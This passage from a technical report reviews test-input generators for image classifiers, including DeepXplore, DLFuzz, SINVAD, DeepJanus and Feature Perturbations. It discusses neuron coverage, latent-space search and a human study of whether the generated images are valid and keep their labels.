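If DeepXplore followed the gradient freely, it would change every pixel by a different amount and cover the picture in noise. Pei and colleagues therefore adjust the gradient before each step. Pixel values must stay between 0 and 255, and the tester chooses one of three further constraints:

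- **Lighting.** All pixels become brighter or darker by the same amount. The average of the gradient decides which.
- **A single rectangle.** Only the pixels inside one small rectangle may change, as if something covered part of the lens.
- **Specks of dirt.** Several tiny patches may become darker but not brighter.

The lighting constraint is in effect an input model with one parameter. It uses no information about what a photograph shows, so it works on any photograph but cannot vary any property of the object itself.

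Using only this constraint and 2,000 seeds for each network, DeepXplore found between 1,969 and 1,996 disagreements for the three ImageNet classifiers and between 827 and 1,968 for the three digit classifiers. Some of these disagreements may involve pictures that people could no longer recognise, since the constraint allows a picture to be darkened all the way to black.

### DLFuzz: one network and a short distance

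A tester may have only one network. Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *DLFuzz*, removed the need for a second by comparing a network's answer on the changed image with its answer on the original. Their score is

$$\text{obj}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}c_i-c+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{m}n_i$$

where c is the confidence in the seed's class, the c<sub>i</sub> are the confidences in the k next most likely classes, and the n<sub>i</sub> are the outputs of m neurons that DLFuzz is trying to activate. By default, k is 4 and m is 10. Gradient ascent on this score lowers the confidence in the seed's class and raises its closest rivals, so the search is untargeted.

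DLFuzz also uses a technique from fuzzing, which tests programs with large numbers of altered inputs. When a changed image increases neuron coverage and is within a distance of 0.02 of the original, DLFuzz saves it as a new starting point, so one seed can lead to several failures. The limit applies only to these starting points, and DLFuzz reports any changed image that receives a new answer. On digits, the reported images were on average less than 0.3 from their seeds, compared with 8.26 for DeepXplore's.

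DLFuzz produced 2.4 to 6.8 times as many failures as DeepXplore from the same number of seeds. Much of this advantage may come from how failures are counted, because DeepXplore stops working on a seed after one disagreement. Pei and colleagues had warned that such counts are a poor measure of test quality, since tiny changes to one failing image produce many more failing images with the same cause.

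### Two meanings of "different behaviour"

The two tools look for different events, as these invented answers show. The seed is a 5.

| Image | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 5 | 5 |
| Seed with faint noise | 6 | 6 |
| Seed, much darker | 5 | 6 |

DLFuzz would report the noisy image when testing either network, because the answer changes from 5 to 6. DeepXplore would not report that image, because A and B agree on it, but it would report the darker image, on which they disagree. DLFuzz would find no failure in the darker image when testing A. When testing B, it would probably not reach that image, because it favors tiny changes.

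Guo and colleagues reason that if the two answers DLFuzz compares differ, at least one must be wrong, but both could be right if the 5 has really become a 6. DeepXplore's comparison would still be sound in that case, although A would be the network at fault. It is unsound only when the image has no single right answer.

DLFuzz's seed and changed image form a frontier pair if the network classifies the seed correctly and the change preserves the correct label. But because the seeds are unlabeled, DLFuzz can also report cases where the network misclassifies the seed and classifies the changed image correctly. DeepXplore's result is not a frontier pair because it is a single image on which two systems differ.

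Testing by disagreement has since moved away from changing pixels directly. *DiffGAN* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) searches the input space of a learned image generator instead. It needs only the outputs of the two networks, not their weights. On eight pairs of classifiers, it found four times as many disagreements as an earlier method within the same testing budget.

### Neuron coverage as a guide

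Both tools partly aim to activate new neurons, but DeepXplore's own results give reason to doubt that this is useful. Pei and colleagues ran it on digits with and without the coverage term, three times each. The term raised coverage by just over one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14%. They considered this worthwhile because the images became more diverse. But they measured diversity as the average pixel distance between the images and their seeds, so the increase shows that the images had changed more, not that they revealed more kinds of failure.

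Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues tested the idea on a much larger scale in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). They added a coverage term to two standard methods for making adversarial examples and generated 2,095 test sets for eight networks. Coverage correlated strongly and positively with success at fooling the network in only 2 of 64 results, and negatively in 33. In 44 of 64, it also correlated negatively with automatic measures of how natural the images looked. They warn against using coverage as a goal for generating tests, though they do not call it useless.

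An earlier short paper, *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), offers a likely explanation. It attributes the failures that high-coverage testing finds mainly to the accompanying search for adversarial examples. In DeepXplore and DLFuzz, that would mean the confidence terms account for most of the failures found. However, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) found in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* that retraining a network with gradient-based adversarial methods did not repair the defects that coverage-driven methods had uncovered, so these methods may find failures of a different kind.

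*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) surveys many proposed refinements, including measures that track combinations of neurons or paths through several layers. Later work still does not support the original idea. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) examined a leading successor that measures how widely neuron outputs vary, and found that shuffling the order of the test images lowered its value by up to 10.42%. They also argue that coverage differs from the ability to reveal faults, since a test set made up entirely of edge cases may expose many faults and still cover little.

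Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested transformer language models, the type behind modern chatbots. Of 10,000 randomly altered texts, 1,589 changed the model's answer. Using neuron coverage as a guide raised this to 1,604, a difference small enough to be chance. Combining it with two measures that reward unusually extreme neuron outputs gave 2,045. Coverage measures were more useful for comparing diversity, ranking test sets correctly in 26 of 33 comparisons on classification tasks. Neuron coverage may therefore help a tester judge how varied a test set is, but on its own it is a poor guide for finding failures.

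### A radius measured from a printed 5

Riccio and Tonella compared DLFuzz with DeepJanus on their strong and weak digit classifiers. Both tools started from the same seeds, and DLFuzz used its best published settings. The table compares DLFuzz's outer radius with DeepJanus's, both measured from the same printed 5.

| Tool | Strong classifier | Weak classifier | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
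| DeepJanus | 10.597 ± 0.188 | 10.328 ± 0.078 | < 0.001 |
| DLFuzz | 9.889 ± 0.275 | 9.976 ± 0.115 | 0.385 |

DLFuzz's radius did not distinguish the two classifiers and was even slightly larger for the weak one. Riccio and Tonella conclude that DeepJanus explores the frontier more thoroughly. They point out that DLFuzz makes small changes and that its only source of diversity is the choice of seeds.

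The radius is a poor measure for a tool of this kind, though. Suppose a seed lies 9.9 from the printed 5 and DLFuzz moves it by 0.3 in a direction unrelated to the typeface. The new distance is √(9.9² + 0.3²), or about 9.905. Almost all of that is the seed's initial distance, which was already a weakness of DeepJanus's radius. Even if DLFuzz needed twice as large a change to fool the strong classifier as the weak one, their radii would barely differ.

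It would be fairer to measure how far each image had moved from its own seed when the classifier's answer changed. DLFuzz would need to be modified for this, because it does not search for the smallest change that alters the answer. The comparison does show that DLFuzz's images give little information about how far a digit's shape can vary before a classifier fails, which is what DeepJanus was built to find out.

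Riccio and Tonella could not extend the comparison to roads because DLFuzz alters single stored images, and a car leaves its lane only after a sequence of steering decisions.

### Robustness and generalisation

A classifier is robust if small disturbances to an image do not change its output. It generalises well if it handles new images from its domain, such as a 5 in a stranger's handwriting. Adding faint noise to a familiar 5 tests robustness but not generalisation, because the handwriting stays the same. This is the main objection to DLFuzz as a general testing tool. Riccio and Tonella describe the digits it generates as blurred, noisy versions of the originals, and regard pixel changes as a matter for security testing. Kim and colleagues, who include Tonella, add that for functional testing, correct behaviour on ordinary and boundary inputs matters at least as much as resistance to deliberate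 manipulation.

DLFuzz's small changes have the advantage that they tend to preserve the correct label. Guo and colleagues, who developed DLFuzz, inspected all 366 images it had generated and found none that had changed class. DeepJanus's larger changes preserved the label less reliably, as the survey of its digits showed. The failures DLFuzz finds may be unlikely in ordinary use, but there is seldom any doubt that the network is wrong. The comparison of five generators later in this report includes independent ratings of both DeepXplore and DLFuzz.

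Small changes may also have some use in functional testing. Kim and colleagues created 101 faulty versions of a CIFAR-10 classifier by introducing typical developer mistakes. The original test images exposed 44 of them, and the same images with adversarial disturbances too weak to change the original classifier's answers exposed 46. The gain is tiny, but Kim and colleagues expect such images to be useful when a network is retrained, because they lie closer to the decision boundary, where a new version may start to fail.

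DeepXplore falls between the two aims. A real car will drive on darker roads and with dirty camera lenses, so DeepXplore's changes are closer to ordinary use than faint noise is. But they alter only the conditions under which the camera took the picture. Neither tool can turn a dog's head or rewrite a 5 in different handwriting.

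## SINVAD: searching the latent space of a variational autoencoder

Rewriting a 5 in different handwriting changes hundreds of pixels together. SINVAD can make such changes without a hand-built model of the strokes because it searches the latent space of a variational autoencoder. Kang and colleagues introduced it in a 2020 workshop paper. Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2024) extended the work in *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike* with a large survey and experiments on shrunken ImageNet photographs. They share the objection that pixel noise matters little in ordinary use, and add that a developer would not know how to fix the failures it causes. They therefore want the search to stay among realistic images from the start.

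### How a variational autoencoder learns

The encoder of a variational autoencoder doesn't turn a picture into one fixed vector. For each latent number, it gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The program then draws the latent number at random from a bell curve with that mean and spread, and the decoder turns the resulting vector back into a picture. Training adjusts both networks together to make a two-part loss as small as possible. In the version that Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, used for their experiments, the loss amounts to

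$$\text{reconstruction error}+\frac{1}{2}\sum_j\left(\mu_j^2+\sigma_j^2-1-\ln\sigma_j^2\right)$$

The reconstruction error measures how much the decoded picture differs from the original. The sum measures how far the encoder's bell curves are from a standard one, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A latent number with that mean and standard deviation adds nothing to the loss, while one with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.1 adds 6.3.

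If training minimized only the reconstruction error, the encoder could map each training picture to its own isolated point, and the decoder would never learn to produce pictures from the points in between. The second term penalizes this, so each picture is mapped to a small cloud of vectors, and the clouds lie close together around zero.

This is also why nearby vectors give similar images. Suppose the encoder gives one latent number of a particular 5 a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.3. During training, the decoder might receive 0.6, then 0.9, then 1.1 for the same picture, and each time the loss is lower if it draws that 5. Where the distributions of two pictures overlap, the decoder learns to draw something between them, so one shape tends to change gradually into the other. However, the loss doesn't guarantee that every vector decodes to a digit.

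For MNIST, Kang and colleagues used a small autoencoder with 400 latent variables, about half the number of pixels in the image. The search therefore probably benefits more from what the decoder has learned to generate than from having fewer variables to change.

### Searching for the nearest image with a different answer

SINVAD searches for images near a decision boundary by running an evolutionary search on latent vectors. It starts from a seed, a test image that neither the autoencoder nor the classifier was trained on. It encodes the seed and adds random noise to the resulting latent vector to create the initial population. In each round, it decodes the vectors, scores the resulting images, and breeds the next population from the vectors whose images score lowest.

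The journal version also resets randomly chosen elements to the seed's values and limits mutation to the elements that matter most. Kang and colleagues report that this makes the search considerably faster.

The fitness function for an image i that started from seed i<sub>0</sub> is

$$f(i)=\begin{cases}\infty & \text{if } N(i)=N(i_0)\\ |E(i)-E(i_0)| & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where N is the classifier's answer and E is the encoder. Take a seed that the classifier reads as a 5. A candidate that it still reads as a 5 scores infinity, however close it is to the seed. If it reads a second candidate as a 6 at a latent distance of 9, and a third as a 3 at a distance of 6.5, the third wins. The search is thus untargeted, and it looks for the smallest change that produces any other answer.

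The function uses the classifier's final answers but not its confidences, so a tester needs access only to the answers. The search ends up near the boundary because the closest image with a different answer must lie just beyond it. The disadvantage is that all candidates with an unchanged answer score the same, even if one of them is about to cross. DeepJanus's fitness function, which uses the confidence margin, would favour that one. If none of SINVAD's first candidates has crossed, selection can't favour any of them until a mutation happens to cross the boundary.

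### Searching for a chosen level of surprise

SINVAD's other fitness function uses surprise adequacy, which measures how much a network's internal response to an image differs from its responses to the training images. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) proposed it in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* because counting activated neurons gives little information about any single input.

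They record the outputs of the neurons in one layer as a list, called the activation trace. They do this for the training images and estimate how densely the traces of each class fill the space around a new image's trace. The surprise is the negative logarithm of that density:

$$LSA(x)=-\ln\hat{f}(x)$$

A density of 0.01 gives a surprise of 4.6, and a density of 0.0001 gives 9.2. Kim and colleagues also propose a version based on distance. It divides the distance from the new trace to the nearest training trace of the same class by the distance from that training trace to its nearest neighbour in another class. SINVAD uses the density version, calculated on the values that enter the network's final layer, and minimises

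$$f(i)=|LSA(i)-t|$$

where t is the level of surprise that the tester wants. A target is more sensible than a maximum here. Kim and colleagues point out that an extremely surprising input may simply be irrelevant, as a traffic sign is to a classifier of animal photographs.

This search uses hill climbing. SINVAD adds a random number to one element of the latent vector and keeps the change only if the fitness improves. Unlike the boundary search, this search needs access to the network's neurons. The images it finds may not be near a decision boundary, because the network can give a confident answer for an unusual image.

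### Equal fitness, very different pictures

Kang and colleagues used the surprise function to compare latent search with pixel search. Both searches had the same target, but one started from random pixels and the other from a random latent vector. They reached a similar fitness, but the pixel search produced an image that looked like static, while the latent search produced a recognisable digit.

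The starting points favoured SINVAD, because a random latent vector tends to decode to something like a digit, whereas random pixels are static. The journal version made a fairer comparison by also starting the pixel search from real test images, and the results looked like digits with noise added. Both versions rely on a few examples that the researchers judged by eye, but the difference is clear enough to show that static and a neat digit can produce the same level of surprise in a network. The decoder therefore has to keep the search among valid images, because this fitness function can't.

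### How close the images come to the boundary

In the workshop paper, Kang and colleagues tested the boundary search with dropout, which switches off a random share of a network's neurons during training. They left dropout on after training and measured how much the classifier's confidences varied as different neurons were switched off, because losing a few neurons should easily change the answer near a boundary.

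They generated 10,000 images and added up the standard deviations of the confidences over all classes. For MNIST, the total was 0.746 for SINVAD's images and 0.137 for ordinary test images. For a second data set, the totals were 0.785 and 0.020. The results table labels it CIFAR-10, but the description of the experiments mentions only MNIST and SVHN (house numbers from street photographs), so it is unclear which data set the second pair of totals refers to.

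Dropout is also an indirect test, because an image unlike anything in the training data could produce unstable answers without being near a tie. In the journal version, Kang and colleagues replaced it with the gap between the two highest confidences, which is zero at an exact tie.

| Data set | Average gap, SINVAD's images | Average gap, test images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.064 | 0.996 |
| Fashion-MNIST, small pictures of clothing | 0.133 | 0.919 |
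| ImageNet-32, photographs of 32 by 32 pixels | 0.042 | 0.195 |

The ImageNet-32 row is based on 200 generated images, and the other two rows on 10,000 each. All three differences are highly significant. The gap for ordinary ImageNet-32 photographs is already small because the classifier is often unsure about them. These figures confirm that the search reaches the boundary, but not that it does so better than another boundary search would, because they compare it only with ordinary test images, most of which lie far inside their class.

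### Where two networks disagree

With a different fitness function, SINVAD can look for images that separate two classifiers, N and N′:

$$f(i)=\begin{cases}\infty & \text{if } N(i)=N'(i_0)\\ m\,|E(i)-E(i_0)| & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$$m=2+N_p(i)[c]-N'_p(i)[c]$$

Here c is the class that N′ assigns to the seed, and the last two terms are each network's confidence in that class for the changed image. If the confidence is 0.1 for N and 0.9 for N′, the multiplier m is 1.2. If it is 0.1 for both, m is 2. At equal distances from the seed, an image on which only N's classification has changed therefore scores better than one that both networks assign to the same new class, though the search can still accept the latter.

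Kang and colleagues tried this on SVHN with their own nine-layer classifier and VGG-19, a larger, widely used network. They show several house numbers that the two networks classify differently. They suggest that if many such images had grey backgrounds, a developer could infer that one network is less accurate on those backgrounds. But they don't report how many disagreements they found, and they call the results "far from conclusive". The experiment shows that the search can find such images, but its results can't be compared with those of DeepXplore, which found hundreds by changing only the brightness.

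### Detecting mixed-up training labels

It is easier to draw a 4 that looks like a 9 than a 3 that looks like a 4. Kang and colleagues used such differences to find pairs of classes that a classifier confuses. They targeted the search at a chosen class t by giving an infinite score to every image that the classifier doesn't assign to t. This search often fails, and how often it succeeds indicates how easily the classifier confuses the two classes. They made 1,000 attempts for each pair of digits and called the share that succeeded the class escape rate.

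If some training images of 0 are labelled 1 and some images of 1 are labelled 0, the classifier should separate the two digits less well, and the escape rate should rise. To test this, Kang and colleagues trained a series of classifiers with an increasing proportion of mixed labels. They mixed 0 with 1 in the workshop paper. In the journal version, they added 2 with 5, 6 with 7, and three pairs from ImageNet-32, including jellyfish with maze. The classifier normally tells the classes in each of these pairs apart.

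The table shows how closely the escape rate and the ordinary error rate on test images each correlated with the proportion of mixed labels. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

| Data set and proportion mixed | Escape rate | Test error rate |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, up to 0.1 | 0.877 | 0.525 |
| ImageNet-32, up to 0.1 | 0.829 | 0.454 |
| MNIST, 0.2 or more | 0.977 | 0.952 |
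| ImageNet-32, 0.2 or more | 0.911 | 0.930 |

The escape rate was a much better signal of wrong labels than the test images when few labels were wrong, and about as good when many were. This is SINVAD's most practical result, and it doesn't depend on whether each generated image is a real fault.

Using it on a real project would be harder, though. Kang and colleagues subtracted the escape rate of a classifier trained on clean labels, and a developer who suspects bad labels doesn't have such a classifier. The developer could compare pairs of classes with each other instead, but some pairs have high rates because the two classes look alike. Each combination of seed class and target class would also need many searches, and while ten digits give 90 combinations, ImageNet's 1,000 classes give 999,000.

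### What people saw in the images

For the journal version, Kang and colleagues asked people about 400 images of digits and 400 of handwritten letters. They started with 100 seed images of each kind and used SINVAD to move each seed to the classifier's boundary between its class and another. They then moved the same seed to the same boundary with two standard pixel-based methods for making adversarial examples, FGSM and an attack by Carlini and Wagner. Each seed and its three altered versions formed a set of four images.

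About 300 people took part for each data set. They rated from 1 to 5 how much an image resembled each of the two classes, for example a 7 and a 9. Kang and colleagues turned the two ratings into a confusion score:

$$\text{confusion}=5-|\text{target rating}-\text{source rating}|$$

An image that is clearly a 7, with a rating of 5 for "7" and 1 for "9", gets a confusion score of 1, and an image rated 3 for both digits gets a 5. SINVAD's image was the most confusing in 55% of the digit sets and 58% of the letter sets. Its scores were significantly higher than those of FGSM, the next most confusing method, but the effect size was only small to medium. People also took slightly longer over SINVAD's digits, averaging 7.2 seconds, compared with 6.9 for FGSM's and 6.1 for the seeds.

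A blotch that resembles neither class would also have a high confusion score. To rule this out, Kang and colleagues added the two ratings together. For digits, the average sum was 6.12 for SINVAD's images and 6.24 for real ones, and for letters, it was 6.55 and 6.44. Neither difference was significant. This is good evidence that most of the images weren't meaningless, but weaker evidence that they were realistic. People rated only how much each image resembled two classes, so they could not report that a shape resembled a 7 and a 9 equally but was a poor example of both.

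Kang and colleagues conclude that SINVAD's search space matches human perception better than pixel space does. The survey supports this, since the pixel methods often changed the classifier's prediction while people still saw the original character. This match is a drawback for finding faults, however, because a classifier that is uncertain about the same images as people is behaving reasonably. Riccio and Tonella found that people recognised all of SINVAD's MNIST images as digits, but many no longer showed the digit in the seed image.

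### From a boundary input to a frontier pair

SINVAD returns a single boundary input, an image on which two classes are nearly tied. The seed and the result resemble a frontier pair in that the classifier labels the seed correctly and the result differently. But the search only makes the distance between them as small as it can, and they may still look quite different. If the seed is a neat 5 and the result is a shape halfway to a 6, for example, the two images don't show where the label changed or whether the new label is wrong.

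A tester can get a closer pair by moving between the two latent vectors. Kang and colleagues give a formula for this, which they use to show that decoded images change smoothly from one digit to another:

$$i_t=D\big((1-t)\,E(i_0)+t\,E(i_1)\big)$$

D is the decoder, i<sub>0</sub> the seed and i<sub>1</sub> the result. The formula gives the decoded seed at t = 0 and the decoded result at t = 1. Suppose the classifier labels these 5 and 6. The tester decodes the midpoint, t = 0.5. If the classifier labels it 5, the label changes somewhere between 0.5 and 1, so the tester tries 0.75 next. After ten halvings, the tester has two values of t less than 0.001 apart, which decode to almost identical images with different labels.

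Kang and colleagues do not take this extra step, which works only if the classifier still gives the two decoded endpoints different answers. Encoding and decoding can alter an image enough to change the answer. A person must also confirm that both images in the final pair show a 5. Even in a successful pair, the classifier will be nearly tied between two answers on each image, whereas a frontier pair can also contain confident right and wrong answers.

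### Blurred images

Variational autoencoders tend to produce blurred pictures, partly because the reconstruction error often uses squared pixel differences. Suppose the latent vector doesn't determine which of two places a strand of fur is in, so a pixel is equally likely to be 0 or 200. Drawing either value gives an average squared error of 20,000, but drawing 100 gives 10,000, so the decoder learns to draw a grey smear that matches neither possibility.

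Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, give a more general explanation. The loss heavily penalises a model for assigning almost no probability to a real training image, but only slightly penalises it for assigning probability to images that never occur. A model that can't fit the data exactly therefore spreads its probability too widely. To remedy this, they recommend more flexible encoders and decoders.

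To measure how much this matters, Kang and colleagues passed ImageNet-32 photographs of ten classes through a simple autoencoder and a much deeper one, without any search, and gave the results to a classifier. Its accuracy was 67.4% on the originals, 32.6% after the simple autoencoder and 59.5% after the deeper one. With the simple autoencoder, the classifier lost more than half of its correct answers before any search, so a tester could easily mistake damage from the decoder for a weakness in the classifier. The deeper design largely avoids this, but training it can take up to 99 gigabytes of graphics memory.

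For digits, a simple autoencoder was good enough as long as it had at least about ten latent numbers. With only one or two, it reconstructed an unusual 7 as a 3, a 4 or a 9. Blurring remains the main obstacle to using SINVAD on photographs, and Weißl and colleagues saw it again in 2025 when they compared SINVAD with their own generator, Mimicry. Later tools use other generators. Duan and colleagues, for example, chose a vector-quantised autoencoder, which replaces the continuous latent numbers with discrete codes.

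### One vector for every feature

The other weakness is that the latent vector is entangled, so changing one number can alter several visible features at once. The training loss is just as low when every number affects both slant and stroke thickness as when each feature has its own number, provided the decoded pictures are equally good. When SINVAD adds noise to one number, a 5 may therefore lean over, become thicker and begin to close its lower curve in the same step.

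Weißl and colleagues argue that this leaves a tester with little control over the search. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) makes the same criticism of conventional generative adversarial networks, another kind of image generator, so the problem isn't specific to autoencoders.

Entanglement also makes failures harder to explain. If SINVAD changes one latent number and the classifier's prediction changes, the cause could be the slant, the thickness or the lower curve. When DeepJanus changes the prediction by moving one control point, an engineer can see which part of the stroke was responsible. The cause matters because a classifier that misclassifies a slanted 5 needs more slanted examples in its training data, while a closed lower curve may mean that the digit really has become a 6.

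## Are the generated images valid? A comparison of five generators

Kang and colleagues' survey had no option for images that showed no character. In December 2022, Riccio and Tonella posted a study that offered this option. It compares five generators on the same classifiers and is still the main check on the early tools. DeepJanus, Riccio and Tonella's own generator, gave some of the worst results.

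### Five generators and 220 people

DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels, DeepJanus changes the outline of a digit, and SINVAD changes a latent vector. The fifth tool, Feature Perturbations, comes from *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (Dunn, Pouget and colleagues, 2021). BigGAN, a generative adversarial network, draws the seed image from random latent numbers and a class such as "pizza", so no stored photograph is needed. Feature Perturbations then adds small amounts to the outputs of the generator's early layers, which mostly control large features such as an object's shape and position. Like DeepXplore, it follows the gradient until the classifier's answer changes. A limit on the total change helps preserve the class. In an earlier experiment, people judged that about 80% of the images still had the seed's label.

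Riccio and Tonella ran the tools on one classifier each for MNIST, SVHN and ImageNet. Each tool produced 100 images for MNIST and 100 for SVHN, all from seeds showing a 5. Every tool except DeepJanus, which had no input model for photographs, also produced 20 images for ImageNet, all from seeds showing pizza. The classifiers misclassified all 1,080 images.

Two of the tools needed changes. DeepXplore normally looks for disagreements between networks, but here it looked for errors by a single network. On ImageNet, SINVAD searched BigGAN's latent space instead of an autoencoder's. In *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators*, Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2025) later tried to keep SINVAD's autoencoder but could not adapt it to full-sized ImageNet photographs.

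Two people from a pool of 220 recruited online judged each image. For the digits, they chose a number from 0 to 9 or answered that the image was not a digit. For ImageNet, they chose one of four answers: pizza, the class the network had predicted, another real-world object, or no real-world object. Riccio and Tonella discarded any image if its two judges disagreed on whether it was valid.

### How an autoencoder becomes a validator

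The study also tested two automated validators, DAIV and SelfOracle. Both train a variational autoencoder on the classifier's training images. An autoencoder reconstructs familiar kinds of images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a poor reconstruction suggests that an image is outside the domain. The two validators use different criteria for a poor reconstruction.

DAIV is the work of Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*. Its decoder predicts a mean and a spread for every pixel, and DAIV calculates how probable the image's actual pixels are under that prediction. To choose the lowest acceptable probability, it needs a second set of images that are certainly invalid. For handwritten digits, this is Fashion-MNIST, whose pictures of clothing have the same size. DAIV tries many thresholds and keeps the one with the highest F-measure:

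$$F=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

Here TP is the number of digits DAIV accepts, FP the number of clothing pictures it accepts, and FN the number of digits it rejects. Suppose there are 100 pictures of each kind. A threshold that accepts 98 digits and 4 clothing pictures scores 196/202, or 0.97. A stricter one that accepts 90 digits and no clothing scores 180/190, or 0.95, so DAIV uses the lenient threshold. On the real data, Dola and colleagues reached 0.99. But telling a digit from a shirt is much easier than telling a legible 5 from an illegible one.

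SelfOracle needs no invalid images. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) introduced it to warn a self-driving car when its camera images stop resembling those it was trained on. SelfOracle calculates the average squared difference between an image's pixels and their reconstruction. It fits a gamma distribution, a lopsided bell curve for positive numbers, to these errors on the training images. The tester then chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate ε, which gives the threshold

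$$\theta=G^{-1}(1-\varepsilon)$$

where G(e) is the share of the fitted curve below the error e. For one set of driving images, the average error was about 0.038. With the curve fitted to those images, a false-alarm rate of 1% puts the threshold at about 0.065, and a rate of 0.01% puts it at about 0.086. A lower false-alarm rate therefore makes the check more lenient. Riccio and Tonella chose 0.01%.

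### What people and validators accepted

All results in the table are percentages. "Label kept" is the share of valid images that people still assigned to the seed's class. The last column is "Label kept" multiplied by the share of images that people found valid, which gives a rough estimate of how many reported failures were real faults.

| Data set | Generator | Valid: DAIV | Valid: SelfOracle | Valid: people | Label kept | Valid and label kept |
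|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DeepXplore | 35 | 35 | 81 | 92 | 75 |
| MNIST | DLFuzz | 37 | 85 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| MNIST | SINVAD | 97 | 100 | 100 | 58 | 58 |
| MNIST | Feature Perturbations | 90 | 100 | 99 | 54 | 53 |
| MNIST | DeepJanus | 97 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 93 |
| SVHN | DeepXplore | 51 | 99 | 77 | 79 | 61 |
| SVHN | DLFuzz | 100 | 100 | 96 | 50 | 48 |
| SVHN | SINVAD | 100 | 100 | 90 | 9 | 8 |
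| SVHN | Feature Perturbations | 99 | 100 | 81 | 46 | 37 |
| SVHN | DeepJanus | 0 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 5 |
| ImageNet | DeepXplore | 100 | 100 | 90 | 94 | 85 |
| ImageNet | DLFuzz | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95 | 95 |
| ImageNet | SINVAD | 100 | 100 | 60 | 83 | 50 |
| ImageNet | Feature Perturbations | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The 85% figure for DLFuzz and SelfOracle is doubtful. It comes from the paper's summary table, but according to the paper's detailed counts, SelfOracle accepted all 99 of the DLFuzz digits on which people agreed.

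People judged at least 96% of DLFuzz's images valid on every data set, the best result of the five tools. DeepXplore made larger changes, which damaged the images more, and its lighting constraint turned some digits almost completely white or black.

DLFuzz also kept nearly all its labels on MNIST and ImageNet, which supports Guo and colleagues' inspection of its images. Its 50% on SVHN is harder to explain. SVHN's photographs of house numbers are small and blurred and sometimes include parts of neighbouring digits, so people may have misread some seeds even before DLFuzz changed them. The study has no ratings of the unaltered photographs to check this.

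The ImageNet results rest on very few images. A generator could get a perfect score on 20 images even if its true rate were about 83%. All 20 images also started from the same class.

### Why 78% agreement is less than it seems

The validators accepted 84% of the images on average, and their verdicts matched people's in 78% of cases, which Riccio and Tonella call a good match. But people found most of the images valid, and the reported counts imply that accepting every image would have matched their verdicts about 88% of the time.

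A tester who deleted every image the validators rejected would have lost far more valid tests than invalid ones. Across the three data sets, people agreed that 95 images were invalid. DAIV rejected 40 of them, along with 216 images that people found valid. SelfOracle rejected 29, along with 107 valid ones. On MNIST, neither validator rejected any of the 19 images that people considered invalid.

On MNIST, the main cause is the background, which is perfectly black in every training image. Faint noise therefore makes the reconstruction worse, although people hardly notice it. DAIV rejected 59 of DLFuzz's digits for this reason, but people could read all of them. This casts doubt on Dola and colleagues' earlier conclusion, also based on DAIV, that 42% of the tests from DeepXplore, DLFuzz and a third tool were invalid; many of those images were probably legible.

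On ImageNet, the validators had the opposite problem and accepted every image. An autoencoder trained on more than a million varied photographs can reconstruct the edges and textures of almost any picture, whether or not they form an object. SINVAD's invalid images were of this kind, with realistic details arranged incoherently. DAIV's set of invalid images consisted of photographs of celebrities' faces, which contain many of the same small features as ImageNet photographs. The reconstruction scores for the two sets therefore overlapped too much for any threshold to separate them.

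People also had trouble with SINVAD's pizza images, agreeing on only ten of the 20 and finding six of those valid. Feature Perturbations used the same generator, BigGAN, and all 20 of its images were valid, so the difference probably comes from the search, not the quality of the generator. Riccio and Tonella point out that Feature Perturbations keeps the generator's internal values within the range observed during training, while SINVAD has no such limit.

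### House numbers in black and white

DeepJanus did well on MNIST, where 93% of its images were valid and still showed a 5. On SVHN, it had the lowest validity of any tool because tracing turned the photographs of house numbers into black-and-white drawings. The validators had been trained on photographs, with no such drawings among them. DAIV rejected all 100 drawings and SelfOracle rejected 99.

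People recognised a house number in 61% of the images they agreed on. These images are valid even if they look unrealistic. The validators measured resemblance to the training data, so they rejected all 46 drawings that people accepted. A tester who cares only about photographs might prefer the validators' results here.

But even the recognisable drawings were nearly useless as evidence of faults, since only 9% still showed a 5. The tracing is probably part of the cause, because when a shadow or a neighbouring digit merges with the 5, the curves no longer follow the 5's strokes. An input model that fits one set of digits well can therefore fail on another.

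### When the digit really has changed

SINVAD had a different problem on SVHN. People judged 90% of its house numbers valid, but only 9% of the valid ones still showed a 5. Riccio and Tonella print one that people read as a 1. If the classifier also reads it as a 1, the test has found no fault.

Of 100 failures that SINVAD reported on SVHN, only about eight were reliable evidence against the classifier. On handwritten digits, the figure was 58 for SINVAD and 53 for Feature Perturbations. These figures may leave out some real errors, because if people see a 3 where the classifier predicts a 1, the classifier is wrong even though the image no longer matches the seed's label.

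A better classifier makes it harder for any boundary search to preserve labels. Its boundary lies closer to where people would place it, so an image beyond it will more often have changed class for people as well. A low rate of label preservation can therefore indicate a good classifier as well as a poor generator. On SVHN, all five tools tested the same classifier, so the difference between DeepXplore's 79% and SINVAD's 9% must come mainly from the tools.

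Riccio and Tonella discarded images when the two assessors disagreed about whether they showed any digit, which makes the problem look smaller than it is. On SVHN, the assessors disagreed on between 24% and 32% of each tool's images.

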